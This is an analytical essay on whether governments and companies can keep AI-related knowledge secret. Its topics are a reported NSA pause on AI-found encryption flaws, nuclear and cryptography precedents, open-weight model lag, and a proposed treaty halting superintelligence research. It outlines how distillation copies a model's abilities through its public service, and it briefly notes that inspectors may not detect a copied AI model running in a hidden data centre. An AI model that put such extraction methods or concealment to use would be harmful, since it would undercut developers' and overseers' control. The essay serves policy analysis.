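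The evidence for different parts of the story is uneven:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses and reported them to the government | The companies and the government, publicly |
| Anthropic and OpenAI are limiting their models' help with new attacks on widely used encryption | The companies, publicly |
| The NSA asked for a pause, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic complied | Unnamed sources; VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the companies complied |
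| Anthropic's pause began in October | One unnamed source |
| The NSA has proposed clearances and a first look at findings | Two unnamed sources |

Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) draws on reports that The Information, the *New York Times*, Axios and Reuters published within about a week. Four reports are stronger evidence than one, but the news organizations may have spoken to some of the same people. Accounts also differ on how much choice the companies had. Reuters and VandeHei describe a request, whereas Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) calls it a directive and says the NSA's legal authority to impose restrictions is unclear.

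The best public evidence that the government is doing more than advising comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". He said that "who sees what when" was a decision the government "correctly has decided they get to make", but he did not confirm the pause.

### Is a pause worth having?

The main argument for restricting this research is that large organizations need years to replace their encryption. If someone published a practical attack in the meantime, criminals and foreign governments could use it on everyone who had not finished. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now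 plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

Delay helps less with messages that an adversary has already recorded. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can. Withholding an attack method from them for two years protects a recorded message only if its contents stop mattering in that time.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity researcher, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI has endorsed this argument against slowing the research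 while its chief executive defends the government's right to control it. The two positions are compatible only if the government restricts access to the results without stopping the research.

Castro, who writes for the technology think tank ITIF, objects that limits on finding flaws could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried to break it and failed. He also recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating encryption keys, which NIST withdrew after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has a reason to keep a flaw secret, and it would have the chance to do so if it saw new findings first.

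*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) extends the same suspicion to the past. The NSA may have known of these weaknesses for years and used them, in which case an earlier warning would have allowed a slower and cheaper migration. Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA did so. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it discovers, but Soghoian thinks the procedure favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

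Some of the people who lose access are not potential enemies. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers' own work might be classified, leaving them unable to read it. American AI companies, which employ foreign experts around the world, would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. Academics could lose the use of AI tools for encryption research, according to Democracy Now!, although they are among the people most likely to find and report a flaw.

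The case for a pause is stronger for old encryption than for new. Users of the old methods have already been told to replace them, and finding a third or fourth flaw would not change that advice much, though it might make them hurry. They need to know much more about the post-quantum methods they are moving to. On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind several of the new standards, after showing the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. The company said the work had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice. Outside cryptographers found the work interesting but not a threat to encryption in use. If the NSA's proposals covered this kind of work, they would restrict research on lattices just as the economy is starting to depend on them.

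If Anthropic stopped such research in October, it must have finished the published lattice work before then or allowed some projects to continue during the pause.

### Warning users without helping attackers

The government could not persuade people to replace their encryption without revealing that something was wrong with it. On 2 December the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They did not name the systems, and NIST named no algorithms in its statement the next day.

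Outsiders immediately began guessing what the secret discovery was. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known encryption library, inferred from the choice of methods that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Elliptic curves are used in public-key encryption, and websites commonly use a 256-bit curve called P-256. Bruce Schneier, the author of *Applied Cryptography*, wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

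Cryptographers can call a system broken even when the attack on it is too slow to use. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken if an attack took 2^100 steps, which would be about 268 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion steps a second would still need about 40 trillion years to complete it. Nobody has said publicly how fast the new attacks are.

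Valsorda's inference may also be wrong. According to Matishak and Martin, the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and none of them was approved for national security systems. The NSA could have been repeating an old rule. Still, foreign researchers learned from the announcement that American AI models had found something in deployed encryption, and the guesses that followed suggested where to start looking. Readers had learned in a similar way, from the lawsuit over Howard Morland's article, that the government considered an amateur's account of the hydrogen bomb worth suppressing.

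The missing details also made the warning harder to act on. Soghoian reports that, as he understands it, the academic cryptographers who know about the unpublished findings are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Businesses have had to rely on rumours. He worries that they will rush the change without enough testing and cause outages in important systems. If they knew that only one curve was affected, they could replace it first, but without such details they have to treat everything as urgent.

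### What the companies keep to themselves

Most restrictions on knowledge of how to build AI models come from the companies, not the government. In March 2023 OpenAI released a technical report on its model GPT-4 that omitted the model's size, the hardware, the computing used in training and how the company had assembled the data. OpenAI cited competition and safety. An outsider cannot tell how much each mattered, because either could have led the company to withhold the same details.

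In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had also restricted access to their findings on encryption and were not publishing their methods. Attackers could use those methods, which is a good reason to withhold them. But researchers without access cannot repeat the analysis or check it for mistakes, so they have to rely on the companies' and the government's assurance that the flaws are not an immediate threat.

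Companies enforce such secrecy without clearances or secrecy orders, using contracts, access controls and the threat of dismissal, much as Groves's project relied on loss of access more often than on prosecution. AI researchers can also leave for a competitor, a weakness the bomb project did not have. A company can forbid them to take documents, but they will still remember which approaches failed.

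### Could the government classify AI mathematics?

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, has said that officials considered going much further. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss about meetings with members of the Biden administration that spring. He recalled objecting that the government could not restrict AI because universities everywhere taught the mathematics. By his account, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI if it had to.

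Andreessen's account is one participant's memory of a private conversation. He had supported Donald Trump in the 2024 election and opposed the Biden administration's approach to AI, so he had reasons to make the conversation sound alarming. Officials may also have been describing a power they thought the government had, without planning to use it. The history in the account is exaggerated, since the Atomic Energy Act left much of nuclear physics open.

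To do what Andreessen described, the government would probably need a new law that creates something like Restricted Data for AI. The president's classification order does not normally cover research that a company pays for itself. Secrecy orders apply to patent applications, and a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets does not file applications for them.

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that classifying AI research in this way would probably count as a prior restraint. It would forbid private researchers to publish even though no court had found that publication would do harm. Unlike someone who takes a government job and signs a secrecy agreement, a university mathematician has not accepted such limits. The government would have to prove direct and immediate damage, as in the *Progressive* case. That would be difficult for a general method of training models more cheaply,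 because its uses are mostly harmless and any damage would depend on what other people later built with it.

Weights may have less protection than algorithms. Researchers publish algorithms to explain ideas that others can criticize and improve. In the encryption cases, judges protected source code for a similar reason, although *Bernstein* left no binding precedent. A file of weights is a long list of numbers that nobody reads through, and it is useful mainly because a computer can run it. The court in *Junger* said that the government could restrict code because of what it does if the government's interest was substantial enough, and a judge might apply that reasoning more readily to weights. But some researchers study weights to learn how models work and would say that publishing them communicates something. Still, the January 2025 rule, which covered weights but not research papers, was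 probably on safer legal ground than a law classifying algorithms would be.

The reported cryptography pause avoids these questions for now because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge. The centrifuge companies and *Scientific American* were in the same position when they complied with the Atomic Energy Commission. A compulsory first look or a clearance requirement would be easier to challenge in court, especially for a researcher who wanted to publish and had never worked for the government.

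### Has anyone lost time?

It is much easier to find out who in America has paused work than whether a rival has. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and compared this with estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. The source was apparently unhappy about the pause, and the two-month figure measures how long work stopped, not how much Anthropic would have discovered. Nobody outside China's laboratories knows whether they were working on the same mathematics.

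The effect of the controls on models is no easier to measure. Companies never had to comply with the 2025 rule on model weights. The 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted about a month at most, and a foreign developer could have used other models in the meantime.

According to the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which could be another case of independent rediscovery. If both found the same flaw within weeks, other groups with similar models could probably find it soon. If they found different flaws, or one company was far ahead, the secret might last longer. The companies have not published the exact timing of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell which happened. Even a short interval would not show how long a Chinese company would need, because the two American companies have similar computing power and recruit many of the same people.

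Clearer evidence could come from a foreign group publishing an attack on the same encryption, or from the companies and the NSA releasing dated records, as GCHQ did for public-key encryption more than twenty years after Ellis's discovery. But a foreign intelligence agency that found the flaw first would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

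## Which precedent does AI resemble?

Nobody can yet measure how long the current restrictions have delayed a rival, so people who argue about restricting AI research rely on older cases, mostly the atomic bomb. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds the comparison with nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. The Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

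*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is useful across the whole economy, is easier to hide and comes largely from private companies. Hatz replies that the comparison can help even where the two differ, because we learn something about AI by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for it. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but other technologies may resemble AI more closely.

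### Four technologies compared

| | Atomic bomb | Encryption | Jet engines | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people write down the key knowledge? | Physics and design, yes; manufacturing skill, only partly | Almost all of it | The principles, yes; casting and testing skill, mostly not | Methods and weights, yes; experience of failed training runs, only partly |
| Does it need a scarce input? | Enriched uranium or plutonium | No | Special alloys and precision machine tools | Thousands of advanced chips to train the largest models; few for small experiments |
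| How many groups hold it? | One project in 1945; nine countries now | A few agencies until the 1970s; then anyone interested | A handful of countries | Several companies, mainly American and Chinese |
| How easily can experts recognize dangerous work? | Usually easily, once they knew of fission | With difficulty | Easily, though civil and military engines share methods | With difficulty, because general methods have mostly harmless uses |
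| How freely do staff move? | Hardly at all during the war | Freely in universities, not in spy agencies | Between companies, within export rules | Freely between competing companies |
| Observed lead time | 4 years to the Soviet bomb, 7 to the British | 3 to 6 years for public-key methods; at least 14 for differential cryptanalysis | 1 to 2 years for early engines; decades for modern ones | About 2 to 6 months from a closed model's release to an open-weight match |

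AI methods spread much as encryption did. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes a race in which competitors use known mathematics and model designs and gain an advantage through refinements and access to chips. A refinement may be short enough for an employee to remember and explain to a new employer. It may also look harmless. The NSA's reviewers missed the threat in the research proposal that led to RSA, and a reviewer of AI papers would have similar trouble recognizing the threat in a technique that makes all training slightly cheaper.

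Training the largest models is more like making fissile material, because it takes specialized equipment on a huge scale. Ord (2022) calculates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that scientific work took only 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's money, while separating uranium isotopes took about 60 percent. A rival who stole the science would therefore still have had to pay for the production plants.

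Jet engines are the weakest match. Training large models also takes experience, but AI engineers can take that experience to a competitor, and someone who steals a finished model can run it without knowing how to train one.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Once a country can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. They see no obvious point at which better AI stops bringing an advantage, so a government that restricts AI knowledge may never find a good time to lift the restrictions.

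### How long does a secret have to last?

The time gained by a restriction is useful only if someone does something with it. Suppose a laboratory makes a discovery and keeps it secret. Let T be the time until a rival steals it, R the time until a rival discovers it independently, and U the time the laboratory or its government needs to finish whatever the delay was for. The restriction helps only if

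min(T, R) > U

In words, the earlier of theft and rediscovery must come after the work is done.

AI companies have reported flaws in widely used encryption, and the deadlines for replacing old encryption let us work through an example. Suppose a company had found a practical attack in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to new encryption by the middle of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to move their most important systems and until 2035 to move the rest. The table shows which systems would be moved before a rival had the same attack, for several possible delays between the company's discovery and the rival having it.

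| Time until a rival has the attack | Companies' own systems (about 7 months) | Agencies' most important systems (4 to 5 years) | All federal systems (about 9 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as for the best open-weight model | No | No | No |
| 3 years 4 months, as for encryption with a product of primes | Yes | No | No |
| 6 years 5 months, as for the idea of public-key encryption | Yes | Yes | No |
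| 14 years, as for differential cryptanalysis | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The intervals from the 1970s and 1980s may be too long for this purpose, because only a few dozen people outside government worked on cryptography then. Many more do now, and AI can help them search. But the intervals may also be too short, because all three secrets are ones that somebody else is known to have found, and there is no record of how long other secrets lasted.

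A rival may also need time to build what it has learned how to make. If that takes B, the rival has the capability after min(T, R) + B, and secrecy matters only if U falls between B and that total. For the atomic bomb, B was by far the larger part of the total. Soviet spies had described implosion by 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until four years later because it lacked uranium and reactors. For stolen model weights or a fast attack on encryption, B is close to zero, so the simple test applies.

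The American monopoly on the bomb also shows that a government can have enough time and still not achieve its purpose. In June 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. The talks failed by the end of the year, with more than two and a half years of the monopoly left. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world, so a longer monopoly would probably not have saved the plan.

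Britain's use of foil strips against radar is an exception to the test. German engineers had the idea before Britain used it, but Hermann Göring suppressed their proposal, and Britain was still the first to use the strips. A government cannot count on a rival to suppress its own engineers' ideas.

### What the three-month lag measures

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), which uses an index that combines results from many tests of AI models. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

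The lag depends on the date of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Among other open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December 2026.

Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the tests used. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, put the lag at roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Models can do better on public questions because developers prepared them for those questions or because the questions ended up in the training data, so the private tests are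 probably the better guide to general ability. By that measure, a secret might last long enough for the companies to replace their own encryption, but still not long enough for the government to do the same.

Even a precise figure would be only a rough guide to how long a secret method lasts. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 several months before releasing it, Moonshot was further behind than the public dates suggest. But Moonshot also had its model before it published the weights. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) describes trying it through the company's paid service on 23 October, when the lag behind Fable 5.1 was only 52 days.

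More importantly, two models can get the same score by different methods. Moonshot may have matched Fable 5.1 without learning any of Anthropic's secrets, or it may have known some of them for a year but lacked the chips to use them. The lag is also between products that anyone could buy and study. If a company kept an attack on encryption secret, outsiders would have much less to work with, and a rival might need far longer than three months to find it, though one working on the same mathematics might already have it.

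### Distillation

One way to catch up with a released model is to learn from its answers, which AI researchers call distillation:

1. A developer sends a large number of questions and tasks to a stronger model through its ordinary online service.
2. The developer saves the answers, including any reasoning that the service shows.
3. It trains its own model to produce similar answers.

Distillation can transfer part of a stronger model's ability to another model without any secret documents leaking. The developer using it never sees the stronger model's weights and doesn't need to know how that model was trained.

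An AI model can learn directly from another model's answers, and the company selling access produces more of those answers each time a customer uses the service. None of the earlier technologies leaked in quite this way. Soviet engineers who bought Rolls-Royce engines still had to work out how to make the parts, and using IBM's published cipher did not teach cryptographers how to break others. Secrecy rules don't stop a model from leaking through its answers. The company can watch for suspicious accounts, limit what the model reveals or refuse some customers, but the only complete protection is not to sell access.

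Accounts differ on how much Chinese companies have gained from distillation. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese commentary, describes a run of accusations in autumn 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI and three American security agencies. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese developers went about two months without a major release, and some observers took this as proof that they depended on distillation. Moonshot said that the advances in its earlier K3 model came from original design work. 佘 argues that distillation can help a company follow but not lead. Because Moonshot improved its model after the defences were in place, 佘 calls K3.1 Pro a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation.

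That argument works against the extreme claim but doesn't show how much distillation helps. Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or got past them afterwards. The two quiet months are also weak evidence, since companies often go that long between major models. Keeping a model private would lengthen the lead considerably if distillation explains much of the three-month lag. Otherwise, companies would lose their customers for a small gain in time.

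### The case for limiting research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks. Its researchers think superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades.

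The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the withdrawn American rule on exporting weights. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to operate in monitored facilities.

It would also restrict research on subjects including better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of faster AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop anyone in their territory from doing prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

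Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary here because better methods would defeat the limits on computing. They cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At present, someone with 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 calculations. After three more years of progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 27 days. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough, and governments would have to monitor those or give up on the limits. A single advance can also speed up progress suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computing as two years of average progress.

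Scher and colleagues cite Restricted Data, the deemed-export rule, the old controls on encryption and secrecy orders on patents as legal precedents. These laws mostly kept knowledge from a rival while work on it continued at home. The treaty would stop both sides from producing the knowledge, which none of those laws tried to do. The 1975 Asilomar conference, also on their list, is a closer precedent. Biologists there agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. But they gave up only some experiments in a young field, while the treaty would close off the main business of some of the world's largest companies.

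If everyone halts research, rivals have no new methods to steal, which gives a universal halt a clear advantage over secrecy. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up, so Scher and colleagues want a treaty that covers the whole world.

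Governments would agree to restrict AI research only if they could tell whether others were cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods. Some are familiar, such as rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and permanent auditors like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator stations at every nuclear power plant. Others are new, including AI programs that would read a company's code and report only signs of forbidden work. Probably tens of thousands of people at most can advance the most capable models, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. Scher estimates that making the research illegal would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

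The main difficulty is that much of this research leaves few traces. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s or equivalent chips for about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known technique could reliably find every group of chips that small. Scher argues that many ideas succeed in small tests but fail in large ones, so a serious secret project would eventually need equipment that is easier to detect. This argument weakens as AI takes over more of the research, because inspectors can interview a scientist but may never learn that a copied AI model is running in a hidden data centre. Scher is unsure whether verification would work, and warns that governments could misuse it for surveillance and political repression.

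### The case against relying on secrecy

Ord's history of the bomb gives a reason to doubt that a laboratory could keep a lead by guarding its ideas. Ord infers from the record of Soviet spying that even an AI developer with security as strict as Los Alamos would lose key ideas in "roughly 2 months to 2 years". Two wartime leaks fit the ends of that range. The British report that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow about two months after it was completed in July 1941, and the news that plutonium could fuel a bomb took about two years to get there. Ord expects secrets to be harder to keep in peacetime or in a commercial company.

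Ord concludes from this that developers should do safety research while they build powerful AI, rather than leave it until just before the AI reaches general intelligence, because rivals would be too close behind to allow time for it. This argument counts against depending on secrecy, but it doesn't rule out every attempt at it.

Ord himself raises the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, and it had an existing network of agents and many sympathizers in the West. He thinks AI researchers who believe in openness might leak for similar reasons. A second objection is that Ord too readily assumes a leaked idea will put a rival close behind. Soviet leaders did little with the British report for about a year, and knowing about plutonium did not give them a reactor. But AI rivals already have data centres and experienced staff, so they could use a leaked method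 much faster than Soviet physicists could.

Zaidi and Dafoe worry more about how secrecy affects the government that imposes it. General Groves could win arguments by saying that his opponents did not know the facts. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Leo Szilard thought the Soviet Union could find good uranium ore and build a bomb fairly quickly, but secrecy rules kept them from making that case effectively. President Truman came to expect a long American monopoly, largely because of Groves.

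Secrecy also kept information from the military. In January 1946 American planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed that the air force would need 98 atomic bombs and another 98 in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The bases the bombers were to use had no storage for the bombs and no loading pits. Truman himself was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few bombs there were.

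Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy also harmed diplomacy. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 made the public more anxious to protect the "atomic secret" and less willing to support international control. Secrecy may also have increased mistrust between Washington and Moscow, but Stalin and Truman had many other reasons to distrust each other, so this part of the argument is less certain than the part about planning failures. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps diplomacy by letting leaders make offers that their own public would punish.

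Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy and wants to give the American government "space and time" to deal with threats from advanced AI. A crash programme to reach a goal first would reduce both. Gibbons does accept one part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide by themselves to release models that might eventually harm millions of people. Stricter secrecy would make that problem worse if it left even fewer people able to question such decisions.

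Supporters of the MIRI treaty can answer many of these points. They also oppose a race, and they do not need to keep a lead over China if China has stopped too. The public could also debate a treaty, which it could not do with the Manhattan Project.

The critics can still reasonably reply that, under the treaty, researchers who stumbled on a forbidden method would have to report it through secure channels, and a small international body would decide what others could study. Like Groves, its officials would know things their critics did not. If they set the wrong limits, outside scientists might be unable to prove it without breaking the rules.

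Some critics doubt that a delay would change much in the long run. *reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, but probably to several countries at once. A pause in AI might likewise let companies and countries reach the same ability at the same time. The treaty's defenders could reply that the extra years would let researchers learn how to control such systems, and that this matters more than who builds them first. Whether the delay would lead to a better outcome depends largely on how much progress those researchers would make, which cannot be determined from any historical case.

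### Chips are easier to control than ideas

A middle view is that governments should concentrate on computing hardware and leave most research alone. Hatz describes several proposals that treat advanced chips as AI's equivalent of fissile material. One, "Chips for Peace", would have member countries regulate their most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries outside the group. The rules on nuclear weapons have caused resentment by dividing the world into countries that have the technology and countries that don't, and such a group could do the same.

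AI chips are in some ways easier to control than encryption ever was. Scher and colleagues explain that Nvidia designs the great majority of them and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors they use. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much power and space. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000 H100 chips, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect great difficulty below 100.

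Controlling chips would also damage open discussion less, since researchers could keep publishing and checking one another's work. But chips have far more civilian uses than plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe think controls on the nuclear supply chain would disrupt industry less than controls on AI would.

Uranium shows how such a control can weaken. According to Ord, the wartime American and British hold on uranium ore could not last because low-grade ore was too common. Separation methods also improved. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because of practical problems, but after the war small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work with fairly minor changes. Centrifuges proved about 50 times more efficient than the other ways of separating uranium. Controls that covered only enormous plants would have missed the smaller ones that followed.

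AI research could weaken chip controls in the same way, and much faster if the yearly threefold gain continues. China is also developing its own chip industry. The best reply is that controls can be useful without lasting forever, and that inspectors can lower the limits as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would also lower the limits, but they think hardware limits would fail without limits on research. Those who prefer to control only chips would have to accept that the controls will probably expire, and decide in advance what to finish before then.
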